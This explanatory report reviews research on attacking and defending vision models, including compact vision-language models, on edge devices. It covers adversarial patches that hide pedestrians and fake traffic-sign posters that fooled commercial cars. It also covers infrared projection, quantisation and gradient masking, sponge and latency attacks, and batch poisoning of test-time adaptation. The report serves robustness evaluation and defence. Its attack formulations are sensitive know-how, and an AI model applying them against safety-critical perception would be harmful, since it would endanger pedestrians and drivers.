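An attack optimised in a simulator can weaken when the real scene differs from the simulated one. *Towards Universal Physical Adversarial Attacks via a Joint Multi-Objective and Multi-Model Optimization* (2026) describes vehicle camouflage optimised in a driving simulator. A pattern made for an SUV also worked on a simulated sports car and a minibus. On a real 1:18 scale model, the success rate fell to between 66% and 73%, depending on the type of detector. The paper attributes the fall mainly to differences between the simulated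 and real scenes.

### Eleven models on familiar and unfamiliar images

Liang, Luo and Yuan (2026), in *A Unified Evaluation Framework of Physical Adversarial Robustness*, tested how well patches carry over to new streets. They compared six object detectors with five compact vision-language models (VLMs). Three of the detectors recognise a fixed list of classes, and the other three search for whatever a text prompt names. The VLMs take an image and a written request, such as "detect all people", and write out the coordinates of a box. They have between 1.3 and 3.1 billion parameters, few enough for embedded hardware.

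For each model, Liang and colleagues optimised one white-box patch on 1,324 photographs, each showing one person. They pasted it on the middle of the body, sized to leave the head and limbs visible. Random transformations rotated the patch by up to 20 degrees either way and changed its brightness by up to 10%. Two small penalties discouraged unprintable colours and abrupt changes between neighbouring pixels.

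The main part of the loss depended on the model. For a detector with a fixed list of classes, it was the highest confidence score for a person. For a prompted detector, it was the best match between any region of the image and the word "person". For a VLM, it was the probability of the token, or unit of text, that begins the box.

The test images were 331 held-out photographs from the same three collections and 999 daytime street images from the Waymo Open Dataset, taken from a moving vehicle. Any square on a person's chest covers part of the body, so a plain one may also make a model miss the person. To separate this effect from the attack, Liang and colleagues first pasted on a grey square of the same size. They kept only the images where the model still found the person, meaning that its box and the true box shared at least half of the area they covered together. If G is this control set,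 and fᵢ is 1 when the adversarial patch makes the model lose the person in image i and 0 otherwise, the conditional attack success rate is

$$\text{cASR}=\frac{1}{|G|}\sum_{i\in G} f_i.$$

They also sorted the failures into three types: omission, where the model returns no box; substitution, where it puts the box on the patch; and displacement, where the box matches neither the patch nor the person. The table combines substitution and displacement as "wrong box". All figures are percentages of the control set, and small discrepancies come from rounding.

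| Model | Familiar: cASR | No box | Wrong box | Waymo: cASR | No box | Wrong box |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Fixed-list detectors* | | | | | | |
| YOLO11s | 78.3 | 72.8 | 5.5 | 86.1 | 81.5 | 4.6 |
| YOLO26s | 65.3 | 62.2 | 3.1 | 38.7 | 31.0 | 7.6 |
| RT-DETRv2 | 61.9 | 53.5 | 8.4 | 80.4 | 61.2 | 19.2 |
| *Prompted detectors* | | | | | | |
| YOLO-World | 18.2 | 15.6 | 2.5 | 25.3 | 22.4 | 2.9 |
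| GDINO-Tiny | 63.6 | 49.4 | 14.2 | 62.1 | 8.8 | 53.3 |
| GDINO-Base | 54.9 | 29.9 | 25.0 | 40.2 | 1.4 | 38.9 |
| *VLMs* | | | | | | |
| MiniCPM-V 4.6 | 9.2 | 0.7 | 8.4 | 9.6 | 0.0 | 9.6 |
| InternVL3-2B | 57.7 | 56.7 | 1.0 | 35.4 | 4.6 | 30.8 |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 20.1 | 0.0 | 20.2 | 39.7 | 0.0 | 39.7 |
| PaliGemma 2-3B | 55.2 | 53.4 | 1.9 | 15.4 | 8.9 | 6.4 |
| LFM2.5-VL-3B | 14.3 | 0.0 | 14.3 | 5.8 | 0.0 | 5.8 |

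On the new streets, the attack's success rate rose for five models and fell for six, though two of these changes were under two points. Accuracy without a patch would not have predicted whether a model's rate rose or fell. YOLO11s and YOLO26s have the same number of parameters, and each finds about 75% of the Waymo pedestrians when there is no patch, but the attack succeeds on 86% of the control set for YOLO11s and 39% for YOLO26s.

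The rates for some VLMs may be low partly because the attack suits them badly. InternVL3-2B and PaliGemma 2-3B produce a special token before each box, so suppressing that token removes the box. The other three write coordinates as ordinary text, so they have no such token. An adaptive attack might target the coordinates instead.

MiniCPM-V 4.6 has the lowest attack success rate on familiar images, but that result calls for caution. When Liang and colleagues reworded the request and left the patch unchanged, the rate rose from 9% to as much as 43%. Rewording lowered InternVL3-2B's rate from 58% to as little as 28%.

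The operator's settings matter for detectors too. GDINO-Tiny loses 64% of the control set if it reports only boxes with a confidence of at least 0.3, but 4.5% with a threshold of 0.1. Lowering the threshold as a defence would normally bring more false alarms.

### Why a lower success rate can mislead

InternVL3-2B seems more robust on Waymo, where its conditional rate falls from 57.7% to 35.4%, but that rate covers only the pedestrians it finds when there is no patch. These are 27.6% of the Waymo pedestrians (about 276 of 999), probably including many of the easiest to find. In each familiar collection, the model finds more than 90% of the people without a patch.

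Its control set contains 305 images, more than the 276 in which it finds the person without any patch. The control set can be larger because Liang and colleagues define it using only the images with the grey square. The model must therefore detect at least 29 people only when the square is present. Liang and colleagues don't explain why. The square may help the model locate the body, or it may shift the predicted box just enough to pass the overlap test. MiniCPM-V 4.6 instead finds fewer people with the square, 366 compared with about 510 without it.

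The attack makes InternVL3-2B lose 35.4% of the 305 people in its control set, or about 108, which leaves 197. It might find more than that in the full set of 999, since it could also detect people under attack who were not in the control set. GDINO-Base has a higher conditional rate, 40.2%, but it finds 91% of the pedestrians without a patch, so it would probably still find more people under attack than InternVL3-2B. An operator should therefore ask for both the conditional rate and the number of people found under attack out of everyone in the images.

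The models also failed differently on Waymo, returning wrong boxes more often. InternVL3-2B returned a wrong box for 1% of the control set on familiar images and 31% on Waymo. For GDINO-Tiny, the rate rose from 14% to 53%. Liang and colleagues consider wrong boxes more dangerous than missing ones because a system can notice a missing box, but a wrong box looks like a correct detection. At the junction, a wrong box could lead the roadside computer to put the pedestrian in the wrong place and send that position to approaching vehicles.

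A missing box doesn't by itself reveal a failure, though, because an empty crossing also produces no box. The roadside computer would need other evidence, such as having tracked the pedestrian a moment earlier. Some of the wrong boxes may also be less harmful than they sound, because a box can cover much of the person and still count as displaced if the overlap is below one half. Such a box might be good enough to make a car brake, but not to estimate the pedestrian's distance. The results don't separate these near misses from boxes in entirely the wrong place.

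Liang and colleagues tested only digital patches, not printed ones, gave the attacker full access to each model, and used images with one person each. Attacking a photograph of a crowded crossing at night, without access to the model, would be a very different test.

One of their collections consists of photographs of people in shirts with adversarial patterns made for older detectors. The patterns failed against all eleven current models, each of which found at least 95% of these people when no new patch was added.

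### Processing between the camera and the model

Many systems resize and compress an image before a model receives it. Compression discards fine detail, so it may also remove an adversarial perturbation. An attacker can prepare for this by including resizing and compression among the random transformations used to optimize the perturbation.

Budhkar, Dhara and Sheth (2026), in *The Deployment Gap in AI Media Detection*, tried this against detectors of AI-generated images. People resize, compress and screenshot such images before sharing them, which makes the processing hard to predict. The attack solves

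$$\min_{\delta}\;\mathbb{E}_{t\sim\mathcal{T}}\left[\ell\big(f(t(x+\delta)),\,y_{\text{target}}\big)\right],$$

where 𝒯 contains the processing steps, ℓ is the loss and the target label is "real". Some of these steps, such as the rounding in JPEG compression, provide no useful gradient, so Budhkar and colleagues replaced them with smooth approximations. They confined the change to a strip at the top or bottom of the image, covering 22% of its height, and limited it to 16 levels per colour value.

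Giving each fake its own perturbation raised the share that the CLIP-based detector accepted as real from 5.5% to 78%. The detector's AUC, the probability that it rates a random fake as more suspicious than a random real image, fell from 0.996 to 0.705. With a single perturbation shared by all the fakes, it accepted 34.5% of them. The shared perturbation is closer to a printed patch, which also has to work on many images without being redesigned for each one.

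The results show that an attack can succeed after resizing and compression, but not how much the preparation helped, because Budhkar and colleagues report no attack designed without it. Their AUC and share of missed fakes are safer to use than their accuracy figure. They report 88.5% accuracy under the stronger attack, but a detector that misses 78% of fakes can reach at most 61% on a test set with equal numbers of real and fake images.

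Many image sensors respond to infrared light, which people cannot see, and attackers can exploit this. Carmakers often leave out the filter that would block infrared because the filter makes cameras worse in low light. Zimmer, Lachnit and colleagues (2026), in *Targeted Physical Evasion Attacks in the Near-Infrared Domain*, changed how a model classified traffic signs by shining an infrared torch through transparent film to project a printed pattern onto the signs. The equipment cost less than $50.

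Before optimising the pattern, Zimmer and colleagues measured how infrared light changes a camera's colours. It affects the red channel most, and has less effect in brighter daylight. They then used expectation over transformation to allow for changes in brightness, imperfect alignment and geometric distortion. The attack needed only the model's output probabilities and succeeded in up to 100% of physical tests, including some from a vehicle moving at up to 30 km/h. It works only on cameras without an infrared filter, so switching to a camera with one could stop it completely.

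### Field tests on commercial cars

Simple road tests confirm that a printed patch can work when the camera is moving. *Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection* (2025) tested this by filming a pedestrian with a phone from a car travelling at about 7 km/h. A research detector found the pedestrian with over 90% confidence when they held a blank sheet of paper, but missed them when they held the patch.

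*Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024) reports how earlier attacks performed against commercial sign-recognition systems. Some attacks worked reliably against certain functions, but this success did not generalise, and overall the attacks succeeded less often than expected. Success rates in the laboratory are therefore a poor guide to how well an attack would work on the road.

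One likely reason is that commercial cars often keep a detected sign in memory, even if they miss it in later frames. To hide a sign, an attacker must therefore prevent detection throughout the approach, while a fake sign only has to fool the car briefly.

Suppose a car records 60 frames as it approaches a stop sign, detection in each frame is independent, and the car registers the sign after a single detection. If an attack hides a real sign in 95% of frames, the chance that the car misses it in all 60 is 0.95⁶⁰, or about 5%. A fake sign that is detected in only 5% of frames has about a 95% chance of being registered. Neighbouring frames are similar in practice, so the difference would be smaller, but fake signs would still have the advantage.

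In *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025) chose the easier task for the attacker, which is to make a model detect a traffic sign where there is none. They did this with posters designed by an image generator to look like street art or advertising. In a survey of 121 people, 21% thought the posters showed a real sign.

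The researchers drove two production cars from leading brands past the posters on a sunny afternoon, ten times for each combination they tested. The cars displayed the fake sign in 97% of runs, though this doesn't mean they would have braked. The result isn't directly comparable with the 83% success rate in Ma and colleagues' outdoor tests with research models, which is a share of video frames rather than drives.

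In the outdoor tests, the fake speed limit sign worked in at least 96% of frames in sun, under cloud and at night, but the fake stop sign's success rate fell from 85% in sun to 48% at night. Ma and colleagues designed the fake stop sign using a detector called YOLO v5, and it also worked on six others, though not always at long range. On YOLO v4, it succeeded in every frame within 10 metres but in only 17% between 25 and 30 metres. An older attack that optimises individual pixels transferred much less well to other detectors. In digital tests, it fooled the detector it was made for 98.6% of the time, but fooled none of the seven others more than about 20% of the time.

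An attack's range matters because a car needs time to react. In a driving simulator, Ma and colleagues' poster made the car stop in all ten trials, while the older attack, which works only from about 15 metres, never made it stop. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) cites similar results from earlier work, in which attacks that caused more than 70% misdetection had no effect on a complete driving system with tracking, planning and control.

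Ma and colleagues used a new attack and concentrated on fake signs, which work better because of the cars' memory, so the 97% doesn't show that commercial cars have become easier to fool since the earlier tests. Together, the two studies suggest that a commercial system can resist attacks that work in the laboratory and still fail almost every time against an attack well suited to it.

### Objects designed to be recognised

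The same technique can help a model. In 2020, Salman, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Unadversarial Examples*, reversed the goal and optimised patterns to make objects easier to recognise. This is useful when an organisation controls both the model and the objects, for example when a drone operator can repaint its own landing pads. The calculation is the same as for an adversarial patch, except that it lowers the loss for the correct label:

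$$\delta_{\text{unadv}}=\arg\min_{\delta\in\Delta}L(\theta;\,x+\delta,\,y).$$

Here Δ is the set of changes that the designer can make. Salman and colleagues optimised patches to help a classifier recognise images. During optimisation, they placed each patch at random positions and angles but did not apply fog, blur or any other corruption. They then added the patches to ImageNet photographs and applied 15 types of corruption to the patched images. A patch covering 5% of the image raised accuracy by an average of 31.7 percentage points across the corruptions.

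They also designed patterns for whole three-dimensional objects and tested them in simulated snow and fog. An ordinary classifier recognised the patterned objects more often than the originals, and a simulated drone landed more reliably on a patterned pad. A jet painted white was easier for people to see in the simulator than the standard grey one, but harder for the classifier to recognise.

The patches also improved recognition when printed. Salman and colleagues printed them on an inkjet printer, taped them to four household objects and photographed the objects with a phone from many angles. Recognition rose from 22% to 83% for a toy racing car, from 22% to 44% for an eggnog container, from 39% to 56% for a coffee pot and from 67% to 83% for a model plane. Because the test covered only four objects, it is best read as a demonstration.

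A city could put such patterns on traffic signs or road workers' jackets to make them easier for its cameras to detect in fog. It couldn't expect every pedestrian to wear one, and the pattern might need replacing whenever the model changed. Anyone could also copy the pattern onto a poster, and a camera might then detect a road worker where there is only the poster. The city would have to test for that before relying on the pattern.

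## What does shrinking a model for an edge device do to its robustness?

Storing a vision model's numbers in 8 bits usually makes it only slightly more sensitive to noise, blur or bad weather. Using 4 bits or fewer can make it much more sensitive, even if accuracy on clear images hardly changes. Some earlier experiments suggested that quantised models are harder to fool with adversarial attacks, but much of that apparent robustness comes from rounding, which hides the gradients that attacks use.

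### How quantisation works

Models normally store each weight as a 32-bit number. Quantisation rounds each weight to the nearest point on an evenly spaced grid and stores that point's whole-number code instead. If the largest weight in a layer is 1, an 8-bit grid with codes from −127 to 127 has a step of 1/127, or about 0.008. A 4-bit grid with codes from −7 to 7 has a step of 1/7, or about 0.143.

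| Weight | 8-bit code | Value used | Error | 4-bit code | Value used | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 127 | 1.000 | 0 | 7 | 1.000 | 0 |
| 0.62 | 79 | 0.622 | 0.002 | 4 | 0.571 | 0.049 |
| −0.27 | −34 | −0.268 | 0.002 | −2 | −0.286 | 0.016 |
| 0.06 | 8 | 0.063 | 0.003 | 0 | 0 | 0.060 |

The 4-bit layer needs an eighth of the original memory, but its smallest weight has vanished.

Activations, the values that pass from one layer to the next, are harder to quantise because they depend on the image. Engineers usually run some calibration images through the model, record the range of the activations and fix the grid to suit. Cha, Kwon and Lee (2026), in *Test-Time Adaptation of Quantized ViTs via Single-Pass Quantizer-Aligned Recalibration*, write the result as

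$$Q(x)=s\left(\operatorname{clip}\left(\operatorname{round}(x/s)+z,\;q_{\min},\;q_{\max}\right)-z\right),$$

where s is the step, z is the code that stands for zero, and q_min and q_max are the lowest and highest codes. If the calibration activations lay between 0 and 6, an 8-bit grid with codes from 0 to 255 has a step of 0.0235. An activation of 4.1 becomes 4.094. But if glare in fog produces an activation of 7.5, its code would be 319, so the quantiser clips it to 255 and passes on 6.0. The error is 1.5, more than a hundred times the largest possible rounding error.

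Distribution shift can also make activations vary less. If a feature varies half as much in fog as it did during calibration, it uses half as many codes and loses one bit of resolution. Values that were once distinguishable then round to the same number. Cha and colleagues found that a fifth of the channels they measured lost at least half a bit under corruption.

### Quantisation and natural shift

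Cha and colleagues measured the combined effect on ViT-B, a transformer that classifies images. They tested it on ImageNet photographs, both clear and with 15 types of corruption at the highest severity. The last two columns show the share of images that the full-precision model classified correctly and the quantised model misclassified.

| Bits for weights and activations | Accuracy, clear | Accuracy, corrupted | Overturned, clear | Overturned, corrupted |
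|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 84.3% | 55.6% | – | – |
| 8 | 84.1% | 54.4% | 1.1% | 3.8% |
| 6 | 82.7% | 47.7% | 3.5% | 11.8% |
| 4 | 82.9% | 47.3% | 3.2% | 11.9% |
| 3 | 76.8% | 28.4% | 10.2% | 29.7% |

Clipping explains very little of this. At 6 bits, it affected 0.045% of activations on clear images and 0.035% on corrupted ones, and the total quantisation error changed by about 3% at most. But the margin, the winning class's lead in score over the others, fell from 3.78 to 2.05 in the full-precision model, so an error of the same size overturned more answers. A smaller margin should help an attacker too, though Cha and colleagues did not test that.

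Accuracy on corrupted images depends on the quantisation method and on whether the weights or the activations get fewer bits, as well as on the number of bits. The results at 6 and 4 bits come from two different methods, and using the 4-bit method at 6 bits raised accuracy from 47.7% to 54.8%. With 4-bit weights and 8-bit activations, the model reached 54.1%, almost the same as with 8 bits for both.

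Cha and colleagues reduce the loss by rescaling activations before quantising them, which moves the activations' mean and spread back towards the calibration values. This raised accuracy on corrupted images from 28.4% to 36.0% at 3 bits and added 7% to the running time on a Jetson Orin Nano, a small computer for edge devices. The method is a form of test-time adaptation because it estimates its correction from incoming images.

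The effect on object detectors is smaller, at least at 8 bits. *Quantization Robustness to Input Degradations for Object Detection* (Karimov, Imani and Kazakov, 2025) tested five sizes of the detector YOLO12 under noise, blur, low contrast and JPEG compression. It scored them by mean average precision (mAP), which rewards finding objects, labelling them correctly and placing boxes accurately. Under noise, every 8-bit version lost a larger share of its clear-image score than its full-precision counterpart, by 0.3 to 7.5 percentage points. Under blur, some 8-bit versions lost a slightly smaller share. For the smallest detector, quantisation did more harm on clear images, where mAP fell from 40.5% to 33.3%.

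Karimov and colleagues also calibrated the detectors on a mixture of clear and degraded images. This should have helped if clipping were the main problem, because the grid would have covered the wider range of activations. It made almost no difference except in the largest model, whose loss under medium noise fell from 34.7% to 28.1%. *LoopQ* (2026) similarly reports that two well-known calibration methods were not significantly more robust than plain rounding in robot-control models that act on camera images and written instructions.

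*LoopQ* also reports that QuantVLA, a quantisation method designed for these robot models, lowered their success rate by 10.8 points when the camera viewpoint changed. Robustness even changed with the inference engine, the software that runs the model on the hardware. The city should therefore test the roadside model with the inference engine and camera position it will use.

### Repairing a quantised model with a small module

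*Recti-Q* (Yaghoubi Araghi, Pilevar and Lin, 2026) reduced the weights to 4 bits but did not quantise the activations, so clipped activations cannot explain its results. In DeiT-S, a smaller transformer, quantisation lowered accuracy by 0.9 points on clear ImageNet photographs but by 5.6 points under the most severe contrast reduction. The gap between the full-precision and 4-bit models grew as corruption became more severe.

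The next table shows how the loss depends on the number of bits. The corrupted scores are averages over reduced contrast and three types of noise, all at the highest severity. Yaghoubi Araghi and colleagues chose these four corruptions because they were among the worst cases, so the typical loss is probably smaller.

| Weight precision | Accuracy, clear | Accuracy, corrupted | Corrupted, with Recti-Q |
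|---|---|---|---|
| 32 bits | 79.9% | 34.0% | – |
| 4 bits | 78.9% | 29.5% | 30.4% |
| 3 bits | 73.6% | 12.1% | 14.2% |
| 2 bits | 4.6% | 0.2% | 0.3% |

Recti-Q leaves the quantised model unchanged and adds a small correction just before the final answer. Let u be the list of features that enters the last layer, and z_q the class scores that this layer produces. The corrected scores are

$$z = z_q+\frac{\alpha}{r}\,BAu.$$

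The matrix A compresses the features to r numbers, B turns these into one adjustment per class, and α sets the strength of the correction. Training starts with B at zero, so the module changes nothing at first. It then adjusts A and B to improve predictions on 5% of the ImageNet training images, without using any corrupted images. In some versions, the module is also trained to match the full-precision model's outputs.

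The correction has to work on the features. Yaghoubi Araghi and colleagues trained on three of the four PACS domains and tested on the fourth, sketches. Adjusting only the final scores did not improve accuracy, while the feature-based module raised it from 64.6% to 65.7%, compared with 68.6% at full precision.

On ImageNet, the module increases the model's size from 26.2 to 26.5 MB, still far below the original 84.2 MB. It adds about 89,000 multiplications per image, a negligible number compared with the billions in the rest of the network. Yaghoubi Araghi and colleagues did not time it on an edge device, however. For a task with seven classes, a module of only 6 KB gave about three-quarters of the gain of the largest one. An operator could send a module that small to every camera over a slow mobile connection.

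The accuracy gains are modest. The module recovered 48% of the accuracy loss under reduced contrast, the figure Yaghoubi Araghi and colleagues emphasise, but only 7% to 10% under the three types of noise. Some of the gain may also be unrelated to quantisation. In another network, ResNet-50, quantisation lowered accuracy under impulse noise by 0.15 points, yet the module raised it by 7.4 points. Adding the same module to the full-precision models would show how much of the gain comes from retraining the last layer.

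### Why quantised models can look hard to attack

Rounding can cause gradient masking because it turns a smooth function into a staircase. On each flat step, a tiny change to the input doesn't change the output, so the gradient is zero and PGD leaves the pixel values unchanged. At the edge of a step, the gradient is undefined.

An attacker can avoid this problem by attacking a smoother copy of the model. Huckelberry, Garavagno and colleagues (2026) did this in *Breaking TinyML* using only the labels that the device returned. They submitted 50,000 images to a small CIFAR-10 classifier, trained a larger full-precision network on the returned labels, ran PGD on that network and sent the altered images to the original classifier. The copy agreed with the original on about 83% of images. The table compares this attack with two direct attacks that used confidence scores, both from a 2024 study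 by Costa and Pinto. Accuracy without an attack was 85–88% in every case.

| Attack on the CIFAR-10 classifier | Accuracy left, 8-bit | Accuracy left, 32-bit |
|---|---|---|
| ZOO, which estimates gradients from scores | 87.5% | 24.7% |
| Square Attack, a random search under an ℓ∞ bound | 82.3% | 6.1% |
| PGD on a copy, then transferred | 38.0% | 40.2% |

Quantisation appears to protect a model well against the direct attacks, but it gives little protection against the transferred attack, which has almost the same result on the original and quantised models. Huckelberry and colleagues conclude that their method exploits weaknesses specific to quantised hardware. Their figures better fit a simpler explanation, that both models have similar weaknesses and rounding hides them from some attacks.

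Collecting the answers would take between half an hour and 3.4 hours, depending on the microcontroller, so the attacker needs only temporary access to the device. The attack was much weaker when the task was deciding whether an image contains a person, which is closer to the roadside task. The transferred PGD images lowered the 8-bit model's accuracy from 86% to 76%.

Comparing direct and transferred attacks can also reveal gradient masking. A direct white-box attack should do at least as well as one designed for another model, so if the transferred attack does better, the direct one is probably failing to find perturbations that would work. *AERIAL* (2026) describes this check on models that interpret brain signals rather than images. Direct attacks left a simulated 8-bit model with 22.6% accuracy, and attacks transferred from the full-precision version left it with 22.8%. There was no sign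 of masking, and the 8-bit model was about as vulnerable as the original.

Adversarial patches depend less on fine adjustments to individual pixels than perturbations spread across the whole image do. *Breaking the Limits of Quantization-Aware Defenses* (Guesmi, Ouni and Shafique, 2025) tested patches designed on 32-bit models against quantised ones. On ImageNet, the strongest attack on ResNet-34 succeeded 99% of the time at 32 bits, 64% at 4 bits and 56% at 2 bits. On CIFAR-10, the success rate of a patch transferred between networks fell only from 84% at 32 bits to 75% at 2 bits. Quantisation can therefore weaken a transferred patch, but an attacker who optimised the patch for the quantised model might recover much of the lost success rate.

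Guesmi and colleagues also report that quantised models resist small pixel changes, but some of their accuracy figures look too high. A model trained with simulated rounding and no adversarial examples kept 53% accuracy under PGD with ε at 0.03, while its full-precision counterpart kept 3%. Gradient masking is a likely cause, and a transferred attack would help test this.

These experiments give no good reason to expect 8-bit quantisation to make a model much easier to attack, or to rely on it as a defence. Below 8 bits, the evidence on pixel attacks is harder to interpret because gradient masking becomes more likely. To get a reliable figure, an operator should attack the deployed model directly, test it again on adversarial examples made against the full-precision version, and use the lower of the two accuracies.

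### Small architectures and adversarial training

An engineer can also meet a device's limits by choosing a smaller network, but this may reduce robustness more than quantising a larger one. In Karimov and colleagues' tests at full precision, medium noise cut the smallest detector's score by 59% and the largest one's by 27%. The second-smallest detector took 8.6 milliseconds per image at full precision and had an mAP of about 25% under this noise. The next size up, quantised to 8 bits, took 6.9 milliseconds and had an mAP of 31%.

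A 16-bit version of that larger detector did better still, with an mAP of 36% in 6.3 milliseconds. At all five model sizes, the 16-bit versions were at least as accurate as the 8-bit ones and slightly faster. Karimov and colleagues ran the tests on a desktop graphics card, and a chip built for 8-bit arithmetic could reverse that ranking. Still, engineers whose devices have enough memory should try a 16-bit version before accepting the losses of an 8-bit one.

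Canady (2024) points out in *Adversarially Robust Machine Learning Approaches for Edge-based Applications* that many defences need more computing resources than edge hardware has. Adversarial training is attractive because most of its computation happens before deployment, whereas some certificates require many passes through the model for each image. Canady, Zhou and colleagues at Vanderbilt University made an early attempt to apply adversarial training to small detectors in *Adversarially Robust Edge-Based Object Detection for Assuredly Autonomous Systems* (2022). They added attacked images to the training data of YOLOv3 and its smaller version, YOLOv3-tiny. The attacks were designed to make the detectors miss objects, mislabel them, detect objects that weren't there, or make an error of any kind.

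The full model gained up to 17 points of mAP on attacked images, while the tiny one gained only 1 to 2. Canady and colleagues suggest that the tiny model has too few weights to benefit from the extra data. But they trained the tiny model for at most 200 iterations and the full model for 50,000, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of size. They also tested both models on images prepared in advance, and an adaptive attack on the finished models would probably have reduced the gains.

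The Poltergeist attack uses sound to disturb a camera's motion sensors and blur the picture, so the attacker deliberately causes something that resembles a natural shift. In simulation, the mAP of the tiny model, the one most likely to fit on a small device, fell to zero with or without adversarial training on pixel changes. The full model's best mAP was 28.6% with that training and 14.3% without it.

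The timing of quantisation also affects accuracy. When Guesmi and colleagues quantised a model after adversarial training, its accuracy on unattacked images fell from 78% to 65%. When they simulated the rounding during adversarial training, it fell only to 72%. This takes more work, since the engineer can't simply compress a robust model that someone else has trained.

### Attacks on time and energy

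Canady and colleagues noticed that attacked images often took less time to process, probably because the detectors found fewer objects. An attacker can also try to slow the model down with sponge examples, which are inputs designed to waste computation. The label can stay correct, so a test that measures only accuracy would miss the attack.

*Driving up Inference Energy on SNNs* (2026) reports that the original sponge experiments, from 2021, increased the energy use and response time of language models about thirtyfold. A single input raised a commercial translation service's response time from about a millisecond to several seconds. These results don't apply directly to vision, because an ordinary image classifier performs nearly the same calculations for every image.

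Object detectors give attackers more opportunity to add computation. Many detectors propose a large number of boxes, then remove duplicates by comparing overlapping ones, a step called non-maximum suppression. In a simple version that compares every pair, 100 boxes need 4,950 comparisons and 5,000 boxes need about 12.5 million. An attacker can therefore slow the detector by making it propose thousands of boxes for objects that don't exist. Some newer detectors omit non-maximum suppression, but *TrackFlood* (2026) attacks the tracker instead, the program that links detections from one frame to the next.

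A delay can be as harmful as a wrong answer at the junction. If an attack slowed the roadside model thirtyfold from its normal 30 milliseconds, a car travelling at 50 km/h would cover more than 12 metres before the result arrived. The thirtyfold figure comes from language models and may be far too high for a camera, but even a much smaller slowdown could make the model miss frames. Attackers can also target networked systems. The survey *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* (2026) includes attacks that delay cooperative perception between vehicles.

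An attack's success often depends on knowing which stage of the system to overload. *Energy-Latency Attacks* (2025) notes that effective attacks require a detailed understanding of the whole prediction process. An attacker who has copied the software from a roadside cabinet would have that understanding. Some attacks also raise energy use gradually over a long period, which could drain a battery-powered camera without a sudden failure.

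Pruning may help against sponge poisoning, in which an attacker tampers with training so that the finished model keeps more of its activations above zero, which wastes energy on hardware that skips zeros. In *Sponge Attacks on Sensing AI*, Hasan, Zangoti and colleagues (2025) found that pruning made models for wearable sensors significantly more resilient to this attack. Their result concerns energy and delay, so it doesn't show how well a pruned vision model would perform in fog or against an adversarial patch.

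A simpler protection is to stop any calculation that exceeds a time or energy limit, as *Securing AI Systems* (2025) recommends. This keeps the device running but returns an error for that input. At the junction, that error may be the attacker's goal, because the computer doesn't detect the pedestrian in any frame it abandons. The system therefore needs a safe response to a timeout, such as warning approaching vehicles that the camera's view of the crossing is temporarily unavailable.

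## How can a model that adapts to new data be attacked?

Test-time adaptation adjusts a deployed model using the unlabelled images it receives. For example, it could help a camera's model trained on clear-weather images adapt to fog. Most methods adapt to several images at once, so an attacker who supplies some of them can change the model's answers on the others. In experiments on ImageNet photographs, ten malicious images in a batch of 200 were usually enough to make a model mislabel an image the attacker had not altered.

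### How a model adapts

Many vision networks contain batch normalisation layers, which keep activations on a steady scale. Each layer has many channels, and each channel responds to one feature, such as a vertical edge. The layer turns a channel's activation z into

$$z'=\gamma\,\frac{z-\mu}{\sigma}+\beta,$$

where μ and σ are the channel's mean and standard deviation, and γ and β are a scale and an offset learned in training. An ordinary deployed model keeps using the mean and standard deviation of its training images.

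Fog makes those statistics wrong. Suppose a channel averages 5 on clear images with a standard deviation of 2, and a pedestrian's outline produces a 7. The layer normalises this to 1 before applying γ and β. In fog, the channel averages 3 with a standard deviation of 1, and the same outline produces a 4. The old statistics turn that into −0.5, as if the outline were weaker than average. If the model recomputes the statistics from a batch of foggy images, it normalises the 4 to 1 again.

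Some methods stop there. Others, such as TENT, also update γ and β to lower the entropy of the model's predictions. Entropy measures how undecided a prediction is:

$$H(p)=-\sum_j p_j \ln p_j,$$

where p_j is the probability that the model gives to class j. A prediction of 60% pedestrian and 40% lamp post has an entropy of 0.67, while one of 90% and 10% has an entropy of 0.33. TENT averages the entropy over the batch and takes one gradient step to reduce it. This needs no labels, but it makes the model more decisive whether or not it is right. Related methods treat the model's own answers as if they were correct labels.

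In *Uncovering Adversarial Risks of Test-Time Adaptation*, Wu, Jia and colleagues (2023) tested six adaptation methods on images with medium corruption, using batches of 200. Adaptation raised accuracy by more than 5 percentage points on CIFAR-10, more than 10 on CIFAR-100 (a similar collection with 100 classes), and more than 12 on ImageNet.

Most of the gain came from recomputing the statistics on new data. On ImageNet, this alone left an error rate of 48%, and updating the parameters as well lowered it to between 42% and 45%. When Wu and colleagues updated the parameters but kept the training statistics, the benefit disappeared. This makes the method harder to secure, because most of the attacks exploit the same recomputation.

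### Why one image can change the answer for another

When a model normalizes with batch statistics, its answer for an image depends on the other images in the batch. Suppose a channel has 20 activations, one per image. Nineteen come from ordinary images and have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. The attacker's image produces an activation of 20. The batch mean is then 20/20 = 1. The mean of the squares is (19 + 400)/20 = 20.95, so the variance is 20.95 − 1 = 19.95 and the standard deviation is about 4.5.

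A benign activation of 1 now becomes (1 − 1)/4.5 = 0, although its image has not changed. The attack also shrinks the gap between benign activations of 1 and −1 from 2 to 0.45. Later layers therefore receive a weaker, shifted signal from every benign image in the batch.

Real layers also average over every position in every image, so one extreme value has less influence than in this example. But a network can have dozens of these layers, and a disturbance in one changes the input to the next. In *MedBN*, Park, Hwang and colleagues (2024) found that malicious images resemble benign ones in the early layers and become outliers in the deeper ones. Wu and colleagues likewise found that the attack changed the statistics mainly in the last few of a ResNet-50's 53 normalisation layers.

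Updating parameters gives the attacker another way to influence the model, since malicious images contribute to the average entropy that the update tries to lower. This effect can last longer than that of recomputed statistics, which apply to only one batch, because the model carries its updated γ and β into the next.

### The Distribution Invading Attack

Wu and colleagues turned this weakness into the Distribution Invading Attack. In its targeted form, the attacker chooses one benign image and a wrong label for it, then designs other images that make the model give that label. If X_mal is the set of malicious images, X_B the whole batch, x_tgt the targeted image and ỹ the wrong label, the attacker solves

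$$\min_{X_{\text{mal}}}\;L\big(f(x_{\text{tgt}};\theta^{*}(X_B)),\tilde y\big),$$

where θ*(X_B) denotes the model's parameters and statistics after it has adapted to the batch. This is a two-level problem because the attacker searches for the best malicious images while the model, for each candidate set, solves its own problem of lowering entropy.

The attack uses PGD to lower this loss, changing only the malicious images, not the target image. It recomputes the batch statistics at each of the 500 steps because every change to a malicious image alters them. In most experiments, the malicious images could have any valid pixel values.

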